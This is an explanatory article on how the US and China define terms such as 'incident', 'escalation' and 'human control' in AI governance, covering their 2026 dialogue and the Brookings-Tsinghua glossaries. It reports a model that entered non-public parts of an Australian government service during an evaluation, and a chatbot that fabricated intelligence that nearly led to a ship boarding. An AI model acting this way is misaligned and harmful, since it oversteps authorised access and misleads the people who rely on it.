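# Common terms for escalation, causation and risk in international AI governance

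## What a definition does in an international agreement

International AI governance is the set of agreements, standards and talks that governments use to try to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence across borders. Its vocabulary includes "escalation", "caused by", "catastrophic risk", "loss of control" and "incident". Most of these terms come from older fields such as nuclear strategy, liability law and safety engineering, and governments use them in AI talks without having agreed on what they mean there. When two governments disagree, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the disagreement is about a word and how much is about values, interests or beliefs. An agreement that the United States and China reached in September 2026 is a convenient first case, because each government published its own version of what is plainly the same passage.

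### One agreement, two texts

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for contacting each other about incidents. The White House published its version of the agreement late on Friday 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages, which differ as follows.

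| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI at trade talks a few days earlier, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The prepositions also matter a little, because a meeting in October would have met the terms of the American sentence but not the Chinese one.

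"Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump had complained about the word "AI" on social media, and used the new name in a speech to the United Nations that same month. Four days after the White House text appeared, he signed an order telling American agencies to adopt the term. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The American government therefore named the subject of the agreement before it had a legal definition.

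The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the name, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the next morning. But the State Council's sentence uses "AI" throughout. The two texts don't show whether Xi accepted the word and Beijing's drafters ignored it, or the two sides understood the agreement differently.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. A channel for incidents involving systems of that kind would have little use at present. If the White House simply means AI, the American and Chinese sentences match. This second reading is much more likely, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The obvious difference between the texts is therefore probably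 harmless, and the word they share causes more trouble.

Neither text defines which events count as incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out the omission in the American fact sheet, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan writes that US officials had suggested a narrower system at the talks before the summit, with alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Neither published sentence includes that qualification. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese column on Huxiu about what the two sides discussed, attributes this to their not having settled who judges that a threat is serious, or whether one side could set the reporting threshold alone. The columnist cites no negotiator for this, so it is best read as informed commentary.

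Haste is a simpler explanation for the vagueness. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a column on the agenda for November, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics at the next round. But some of the vagueness may have suited Washington. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A detailed common list of reportable events would be a step in that direction.

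### What happened in November

A week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would share methods of testing AI models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "serious" was new, and no threshold was given for it. On 17 November, the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what qualifies as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. The governments had also not announced a separate date for the exchange.

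The two leaders did discuss AI on 19 November, when the 60 days for the American legal definition had nine left to run. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" would mean. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the month for the next dialogue and did not describe it as having happened.

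Either government could call the Shenzhen meeting the promised exchange. It has not been confirmed that officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, or that anyone has published a threshold for the incident channel. The two governments may have agreed on a threshold in private.

Bessent did announce one point of substance, but his wording of it varied. In the interview behind AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Treasury secretary first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and later he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first commitment covers a drone's choice of route, while the last might exclude an individual strike. Caixin headlined the meeting with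 the position that the two countries should keep AI under human *control*, which is close to the phrase Beijing had used in September and to what the two countries agreed in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Control requires more than involvement, since a clerk who approves every target on a list without reading it is involved in the decisions but does not control them.

### From a word to a test

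A term goes through roughly three stages to become something two governments can use. The first is the word alone, and the September texts go no further than this with "incident". The second is a definition, and a typical one would be that an AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which an AI system leads to harm. Two governments could sign that definition and still disagree about whether a particular event was an incident. The third is an operational definition, which specifies what to observe, where the threshold lies and who decides, so that both governments can apply it to the same case and compare answers.

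The Huxiu column retells a case from a CNN report of 18 September 2026 that can be used to test this. In the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not withstand scrutiny, and the military called off the operation. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to be unaware of the matter, so the story remains unconfirmed.

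Suppose it happened as described. Under the one-sentence definition, an American official could honestly say that there was no AI incident, because nobody was harmed and the ship sailed on. A Chinese official could just as honestly say that the channel exists for cases like this, in which a Chinese ship was boarded by armed personnel because of information an AI system made up. Neither would be misusing the word, because the definition doesn't specify whether a near miss counts.

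To fill in the missing parts, the definition could say that the thing to observe is an AI output that contributes to an order to use force against the other country's ships, aircraft or territory. The freighter case is then reportable if the threshold is that forces have moved, but not if it is that someone has fired a shot. Two officials who disagreed about the case could at least identify what they disagreed about, and a negotiator could propose a different threshold.

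Who decides is the hardest part to fill in. Only the United States held the chatbot's report. If the country that runs the system judges alone, China hears only what Washington chooses to pass on, the one-sided arrangement the Huxiu columnist says Beijing wanted to avoid. If China may demand an explanation, it first has to learn that there is something to explain, and in this case it would have had to wait for CNN's coverage. Better wording cannot remove that asymmetry, but it can make clear which side is at a disadvantage.

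A second case presents a different problem. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. A rule based only on where the damage fell would not require Washington to tell Beijing about the incident, but one based on what the model proved able to do might well require it, since the next network could be Chinese.

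In an agreement like this one, the operational definition supplies the trigger, the condition that obliges someone to report or act. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle first which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It then wanted them to fix which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if it fails to. This order is sensible because a 24-hour deadline means little until both sides know which events it applies to.

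Without an agreed trigger for giving notice, silence on the channel is also hard to interpret. If Beijing hears nothing for six months, nothing may have happened, or something may have happened that Washington placed below its own private threshold. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche sees a related danger that one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack if governments have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

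### What people want definitions for

The two governments cannot simply look up the right definition. The Institute for Law and AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collected 101 definitions for 69 terms that writers have coined for advanced AI alone. Some of the terms describe what a system is, while others describe how developers might build it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous capabilities. The review identifies at least three purposes for which people define AI and does not try to choose the best definition.

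For people who build AI, the purpose of a definition is technological. They want to agree on what counts as AI research, what the field is aiming at and which steps lead there. For people who study what AI does to the world, the purpose is sociotechnical, and they need terms that cover AI's developers, uses and effects as well as the software. For legislators and regulators, the purpose is regulatory, and they need a definition that makes clear what a rule applies to. According to the review, definitions based on impact or capability usually work better for them than definitions based on technical form.

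On this scheme, "super intelligence" is an odd choice for an incident channel, because researchers use the term to describe what a system is, and the channel needs a term for what a system has done. The channel is regulatory in a loose sense, since it is meant to tell officials when to telephone. A drafter could start from the ordinary meaning of "incident" and extend it, by adding near misses for example, or narrow it by leaving out everything short of a threat to national security. The review finds both techniques in ordinary legislation. It also warns that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may not be what experts had in mind. No court can settle the meaning of a term for Washington and Beijing, so each interprets the text for itself.

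The choice of definition can also affect how rival countries compare. The review cites work by Murdick and others, who found that an analyst's definition of AI research affects which measures the analyst uses, and so which country appears to be ahead. A government that sees AI as a race therefore has some reason to care about definitions, even those that seem purely technical.

Precision can also create a problem that the review calls "governance misspecification", in which a rule targets a proxy for what its makers care about, and the proxy is wrong or drifts away from the goal. American export controls in the 1990s applied to "high-performance computers", with the threshold set at 195 million theoretical operations per second. This worked well as an operational definition because anyone could do the calculation. But computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold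 six times within a decade, and the controls became steadily worse at keeping computing power from American adversaries. A threshold for AI incidents based on a model's size or computing power could become outdated in the same way.

### Some distinctions to keep in hand

The September dialogue is a Track I dialogue, an official talk between governments. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, who can try out wording that their governments don't have to defend. American and Chinese experts have already published parallel glossaries of AI terms.

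*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice, that make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their arms. Neither has enforcement or verification, so no formal process will correct a government that reads "incident" narrowly.

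"Escalation" has two senses that are easy to confuse here. Conflict escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a confrontation between states that crosses a threshold at least one of them considers significant. Incident escalation means passing a report of an AI incident to a higher authority or another government. Boarding the freighter would have been conflict escalation, while a call from Washington to Beijing about the chatbot's error would have been incident escalation. Such a call is meant to keep the confrontation from growing.

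Causation, the factual link between an AI system and a harm, is also distinct from attribution, the legal assignment of conduct to a state or other actor. If American forces had boarded the ship, attribution would have been easy, since soldiers under orders act for their state regardless of what software their officers have consulted. Causation would have been much harder to establish, because the chatbot wrote the false report but an analyst passed it on and commanders sent the aircraft.

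## Is the disagreement about words or about values?

Some advocates of better AI rules think missing definitions are a large part of the problem. Warner and Romansky argue in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (2026) that the lack of shared definitions and reliable data hinders the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. Others ask for definitions but blame less on their absence. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in Barbados that countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls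 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such an understanding would require more than agreed definitions.

Colin Kahl, head of the American side in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security, told a Brookings (2025) event that participants had found the absence of shared definitions "a limiting factor" early on. It limited how precisely they understood each other's views. This claim is narrower and easier to believe than the claim that it kept them from agreeing.

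Shared words can also hide disagreement. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of documents from supranational bodies, found that the documents often use the same terms, such as "trustworthy" or "human-centric" AI, for different commitments. It calls this "same terminology, different values", and recommends that institutions build common vocabularies and also state the underlying values openly.

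It is much easier to show that negotiators lack a common term than to show that they would have agreed if they had one. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which is about organisations and not states, has this difficulty. It argues that AI governance is failing in significant part because organisations use the wrong vocabulary, including terms from psychology, but concedes that it cannot show that Microsoft, one of its cases, would have made different engineering decisions with different words. People who work on AI security don't seem to put vocabulary first. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) based an agenda on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. The agenda includes harmonised terminology, but not among the ten items that scored highest for importance.

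### Five sources of disagreement

An American and a Chinese official might disagree about whether their governments' incident channel should cover the Chinese freighter that American forces reportedly almost boarded because of a chatbot's false report. They may differ over meanings, if one uses "incident" only for events that did harm, or over facts, such as whether the false report was the reason the aircraft were sent. They may have different causal models, or beliefs about what leads to what, if one official expects an early phone call to calm the other side and the second expects it to start a crisis over something that would have passed unnoticed. Their values may also differ, if one cares more about military secrecy and the other about a slightly lower risk of a clash.

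Governments may also disagree because their interests differ. A value is what a government thinks is good in general, while an interest is what is good for that government. Two governments could value secrecy equally and still want opposite rules on reporting, because the one with more AI systems in military use would have more to report.

A negotiator needs to know the source of a disagreement because different sources call for different remedies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that translation can resolve a difference in definitions, data collection a difference over facts, and critical tests a difference in causal beliefs. When the disagreement is about values, more information is unlikely to help, and the parties have to negotiate or reframe the issue. Conflicting interests also call for bargaining, usually with something offered in return, because a glossary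 does little for governments that understand each other but want different things. A concession is unnecessary if the governments already want the same thing and haven't realized it.

### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about words. He starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel may agree on everything that the man and the squirrel did.

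Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and partly verbal when it arises only partly from such a disagreement. Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. Two engineers can dispute a sentence because they disagree about a fact, while two diplomats dispute the same sentence because they disagree about what a word means.

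His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the original dispute if settling the new sentence either way would lead reasonable parties to settle the old one the same way.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly about words. If there is none, it was.

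The parties can repeat the procedure if the new sentence contains another suspicious word. The main exception is when people have no other words for stating their disagreement. If "good" were their only moral word, banning it would leave them unable to state a moral disagreement that was still real.

The phrase "under human control" is a good candidate for the test. Imagine an AI agent that repairs software on a power company's network. An engineer can switch it off, and a manager approves its list of tasks each morning, but nobody reads its individual changes before it makes them. The American official says that the agent is under human control and the Chinese official says that it is not. With "control" banned, along with obvious substitutes such as "oversight", they can go through sentences like these:

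| Sentence | A dispute over it would concern |
|---|---|
| An engineer can shut the agent down within a minute. | Facts |
| The agent would obey a shutdown command in the middle of a task. | Facts, in the form of a forecast |
| Approving the task list each morning prevents most dangerous changes. | Causal models |
| A power company should not run an agent whose changes nobody reads first. | Values |

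If the officials agree on all of these, and on every other relevant sentence they can think of, their dispute was about words. The American was using "under human control" to mean that people can stop the system, and the Chinese official was using it to mean that people approve each of the system's actions. If they disagree about the shutdown command, they could test the agent, but testing would not resolve a disagreement about what power companies should do.

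Chalmers also has a shortcut for disputes about what something is. The officials could replace the banned word with two new ones, "control-1" for the ability to stop a system and "control-2" for approval of each action. They would probably agree at once that the agent is under control-1 but not control-2. They could then discuss which of the two an agreement should require.

Interests don't appear in the table, and the test can miss them. Suppose the two governments have signed an agreement to keep AI systems on power networks under human control, and American companies sell this kind of agent. The American official might accept all of the Chinese official's sentences and still insist on the phrase, because without it the companies would lose their sales. Chalmers points out that a verbal dispute can still matter when it concerns a law, contract or promise, because the meaning of a word can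 decide whether someone has broken it.

Philosophers such as David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call a dispute about how a word ought to be used a metalinguistic negotiation. Oda, in *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Cross-Linguistic Disputes*, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a horse is an athlete. They may agree on all the facts about the horse and be arguing about how people ought to use the word "athlete". Officials who argue about whether a near miss is an "incident" may be doing the same thing, and the outcome determines who has to notify others.

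The method also works on agreements. Chalmers notes that two parties may accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. At the Security Council meeting, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called for keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control. Participants at the summit in Barbados wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models, the most advanced ones, under human control. The two officials in the example could support both proposals without agreeing about the power network.

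### What people disagree about when they disagree about AI

There is some evidence on how much of the disagreement about AI risk is about words, but none of it comes from negotiations. Koçak and colleagues studied guests' arguments in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke the arguments into premises, and a third combined the results. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments, including arguments by people who had never met, and looked for where the two were incompatible.

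The debate on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, had 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments. The models classified the conclusions as really contradicting each other in 7,526 of them. They then searched those pairs for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the parties resolved another disagreement. The table shows the average breakdown of these root disagreements in two of the debates. The figures for definitions are the remainder after subtracting the four shares that Koçak and colleagues report.

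| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Definitions | about 4% | under 1% |

For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable, since nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, rather than about words. The dispute still looks partly verbal, because a risk can be manageable even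 if nobody can guarantee that it will never materialise.

Definitions and values mattered more in a third debate, about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measured reductions, but questioned whether a relationship with a machine provides what people value in human contact. Here, values and definitions each caused more disagreement than their share of the premises would predict, but the sample was small and neither difference was statistically significant.

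The figure of 4% is probably too low even for podcast guests. The models first set aside every pair of conclusions that one person could consistently hold, which removed 18% of the pairs on existential risk and about three quarters of those on companionship. Some of the people in those pairs may have been talking past each other, and the count would have missed those verbal disputes. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests that the extraction was reliable but doesn't show that the later sorting of disagreements into types was.

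Applying the figure to governments would be a bigger mistake. Negotiators have to agree on binding text and check that it means the same in Chinese as in English, which podcast guests don't, so definitions probably cause more trouble in a negotiation. Interests surely cause more trouble there too, but the study has no category for them. It analyses the reasons people give, and officials rarely say they are rejecting a text because "this would put us behind".

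Direct discussion ought to remove misunderstandings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week attempt at this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Participants read, made forecasts and talked, spending a median of 31 hours in the worried group and 80 in the sceptical group.

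The two groups' estimates hardly moved. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. One reader did object that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The institute attributed much of the gap to differences in long-term expectations and broader worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

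The choice of question made a large difference. When the institute asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups could therefore sign a statement that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, if it left out the kind and timing. They would still disagree about what to do this decade. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

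These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In a larger tournament that the institute held in 2022, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that the superforecasters underestimated it most. But the finding that people can understand each other and still disagree doesn't depend on who was right. It probably holds for governments too, since these participants still disagreed even though they were trying to understand each other and had no state secrets to protect. Unlike the participants, governments can trade, so two governments with different forecasts can still exchange a hotline for a concession on something else.

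Neuroscientists have had more success with definitions. Blohm, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Collaborations*, describe 15 teams of scientists with opposing views that formed around a conference over four years. The teams often found that part of a controversy came from different understandings of a term such as "representation". For some teams, noticing this largely ended the controversy. But disagreements that are largely a translation problem "seem to be the rarer cases", according to the organisers, who give this as an impression and not a count.

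More often, a team had to split a key term into more precise, operational definitions. This sometimes settled part of the disagreement, and it made the discussion more productive even when it didn't. Scientists can then design an experiment that both sides accept as a fair test. Negotiators can rarely do that, but they could write up an invented incident, have each side decide separately whether it is reportable, and compare the answers.

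### Competition over definitions

All of this evidence comes from people with no particular stake in how a word was defined. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks states and companies do have a stake, and argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that warnings about AI fail to produce cooperation because defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition. Nuclear weapons have dangers that anyone can measure, such as blast yield and fallout, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger of AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Each party can therefore promote the definition that suits it.

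In Dong's account, the United States emphasises existential risks from frontier models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where its experience of regulating data protection is an asset. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong applies the same argument to companies. OpenAI talks about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, which is also one of its research strengths. If Dong is right, governments cannot agree on definitions first and negotiate afterwards, because the definitions are part of what they are negotiating.

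A more innocent explanation for the same pattern is that people tend to worry about what they know, so a company that studies alignment would talk about alignment even if it gained nothing by doing so. Dong's essay has no evidence to distinguish the two explanations, and both are probably partly true. Still, its argument explains how governments could reject an excellent definition of AI risk written by a committee of neutral experts.

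*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, puts more weight on interests. It concludes that better-designed summits or clearer principles cannot resolve the misalignment between the main players. It argues that the United States has nothing to gain from international limits on its AI companies, because it could regulate them at home if it wanted to, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The Chinese objection survives Chalmers's test, because China would still refuse if a negotiator avoided the word "verification" and asked whether foreign inspectors may examine the weights.

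That conclusion is a judgement based on interviews and documents. Besides interests, the paper describes countries that disagree over basic facts and whose values are moving apart. Accounts of the official US-China talks mention further obstacles. According to an article in China-US Focus, intergovernmental dialogue tends to stall over technology restrictions and sanctions. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link the failure of a 2024 meeting in Geneva to the make-up of the delegations, and want senior officials to attend together with real technical experts. Before the talks began, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* noted that people disagreed, even within each country, about which problem the talks were meant to address.

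Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless recommend work that depends on definitions. They want governments to agree in advance on "red lines" for unacceptable AI risks and to set the trigger conditions for emergency powers. They argue that a crisis can briefly make governments willing to cooperate, as the 1986 Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. That willingness may fade before anyone has time to draft definitions, so it can make sense to write them before any government is willing to adopt them.

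### Comparing definitions to find the difference

Definitions can also be useful while the deadlock lasts, as Dong argued eight months before the essay on competition appeared. At the event where Kahl spoke, Dong said that by looking at how each side defines key concepts, "we could begin to map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge" (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*). The aim was to understand why the two sides' definitions differ, not just to agree on them. The two arguments are compatible, because if governments choose definitions that serve their interests, comparing the definitions is one way to find out what those interests are.

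The American and Chinese experts in Kahl's dialogue took roughly this approach when they built a glossary. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they began by comparing the definitions that their governments' agencies had published for their first terms, rather than looking for a lowest common denominator. In *A Frame for Communication Control* (2025), Schmidt and Zhang, a Dutch and a Chinese legal scholar, make the related argument that people who make rules of any kind need a language for discussing interests and compromises. They also admit that a better language won't provide a solution when some of the parties don't want one.

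Suppose that an American definition of "incident" leaves out near misses and a Chinese one includes them. The Chinese side can ask why. If the Americans hadn't considered near misses, the two governments can quickly fix the wording. If the Americans are worried that reports would reveal how their special forces use chatbots, the conflict is one of interests, and a rule that lets a government leave out operational details might settle it. If they say that there would be too many reports, the disagreement is partly about facts, and counting near misses could help resolve it.

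The Americans may give a false reason, but the Chinese can partly test it by offering to fix the stated problem. If the Americans object to the number of reports, the Chinese can propose reporting only near misses in which armed forces have already moved. If the Americans still refuse, the number of reports was probably not their real objection.

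## The parallel American and Chinese glossaries

The dialogue in which Kahl leads the American side is a joint project of the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since August 2024 the two institutions have published parallel glossaries, in which each side gives its own definitions of roughly the same terms.

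### How the lists came about

Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of the event at which Kahl and Dong spoke, also covers the history of the project. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced the talks to a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, after which Brookings proposed a bilateral dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks on the American side, recalled a fear that the two countries would build up military AI with no channel for explaining what they were doing.

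The participants published nothing for the first few years. They exchanged memos, and Meserole thought the most useful were those in which each side described how AI could fail. A government has a reason to cut corners if it believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers, and the memos made that harder to believe. The teams also worked through invented crises and later played war games in mixed groups. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of the scenarios, said they had shown where the two sides disagreed or misread each other.

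According to Brookings, Dong joined the glossary's working group in September 2023, and the American and Chinese teams met in Munich in February 2024 to discuss the first six terms, including lethality, autonomous weapons and human-machine interaction. Both sides published full lists that August. The Chinese list has 26 numbered entries, and the American list has nearly the same headings.

The teams then turned to risk, proposing 20 terms in Munich in February 2025. Each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American nine, which Brookings added in March, include catastrophic risk, unintentional escalation and strategic stability. The next addition came ten months later and was a single term, "loss of control". Brookings added its definition on 20 January 2026, the same date as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary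 Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). By June the dialogue had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The American list still has no entry for "incident", the word the September agreement depends on.

### Two lists instead of one

The introduction to the American list, Brookings (2024), gives the same purpose as Kahl and Dong, which was for the two sides to understand each other precisely. Dong's example was "meaningful human control". In discussing that term, the experts worked out how each country's technological traditions, security culture and perceptions of risk shaped its view of AI, differences that a compromise sentence would have hidden.

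There is probably a practical reason too. Much of both lists consists of quotations from official documents, and scholars cannot amend a Pentagon directive or a paper that China submitted to the United Nations.

At the same event, Xiao described a joint glossary by the five recognised nuclear powers as an encouraging precedent and asked why China and the United States shouldn't reach some consensus on one of their own. At least some of the Chinese participants may therefore see the parallel lists as a step towards a joint glossary.

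Neither list has official status. Brookings states that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative", and that official policy will supersede them. Tsinghua CISS titled its list *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). But the people involved know their governments well. Kahl is a former US under secretary of defense, and the 14 members of the Chinese working group included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

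The American team used government publications where it could, especially the Pentagon's dictionary and directives. It filled the gaps with think-tank papers and sometimes with its own wording. The Chinese team relied on a 2011 dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia, national technical standards and diplomatic papers. It compiled its definition of "intelligent weapons" from two decades of Chinese scholarship.

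These sources don't always agree, even within one country. The American entry for "unmanned systems" excludes missiles, but a few lines later the Pentagon's dictionary defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle. The American team acknowledged the conflict in a footnote. The Chinese entry for "unmanned system" is almost the same as the first sentence of the American one, but it doesn't exclude missiles. Two officials who compared only the opening sentences would think they agreed, and might then disagree about whether a cruise missile is an unmanned system.

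Some American terms have no Chinese equivalent. In American doctrine (how the armed forces are supposed to operate), a "decision point" is a point in space and time at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team offered its nearest concept, the decision a commander makes after receiving an order, grasping the superior's intentions and judging the situation. The difference is one of doctrine, since the American term is for planning a decision and the Chinese one is for making it.

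The American and Chinese glossaries both have a heading for the "chain of decision", with six steps from target identification to task reset. The Chinese team defined all six, whereas the American team defined four other terms from its own targeting practice.

### Autonomous weapons

The American entry for autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it.

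The Chinese list has an entry under the same heading but no definition of the whole class. It quotes a working paper that China submitted to UN talks on these weapons in 2022, which divides them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
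- It kills regardless of conditions, place or target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that go beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must stay under human control and comply with humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The working paper appears to treat a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five features. On that reading, the two entries classify three imaginary armed drones as follows.

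| Drone | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and attacks radars without asking, but an operator can call it off at any time | Autonomous weapon | Acceptable, if it is also reliable and its use is lawful |
| Finds and attacks radars without asking, and nobody can call it off | Autonomous weapon | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| Attacks whatever it finds, learns unpredictably, and nobody can call it off | Autonomous weapon | Unacceptable |

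The second drone is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. It is not under human control, as an acceptable weapon must be, but it attacks only radars and doesn't learn, so it lacks two of the features of an unacceptable weapon.

If the two governments signed a ban on autonomous weapons, it would cover all three drones under the American definition, but a Chinese official who had the working paper in mind might expect it to cover only the last. American and Chinese officials could still agree on everything each drone does. They would differ over which drones to ban, so the difference is mainly one of policy.

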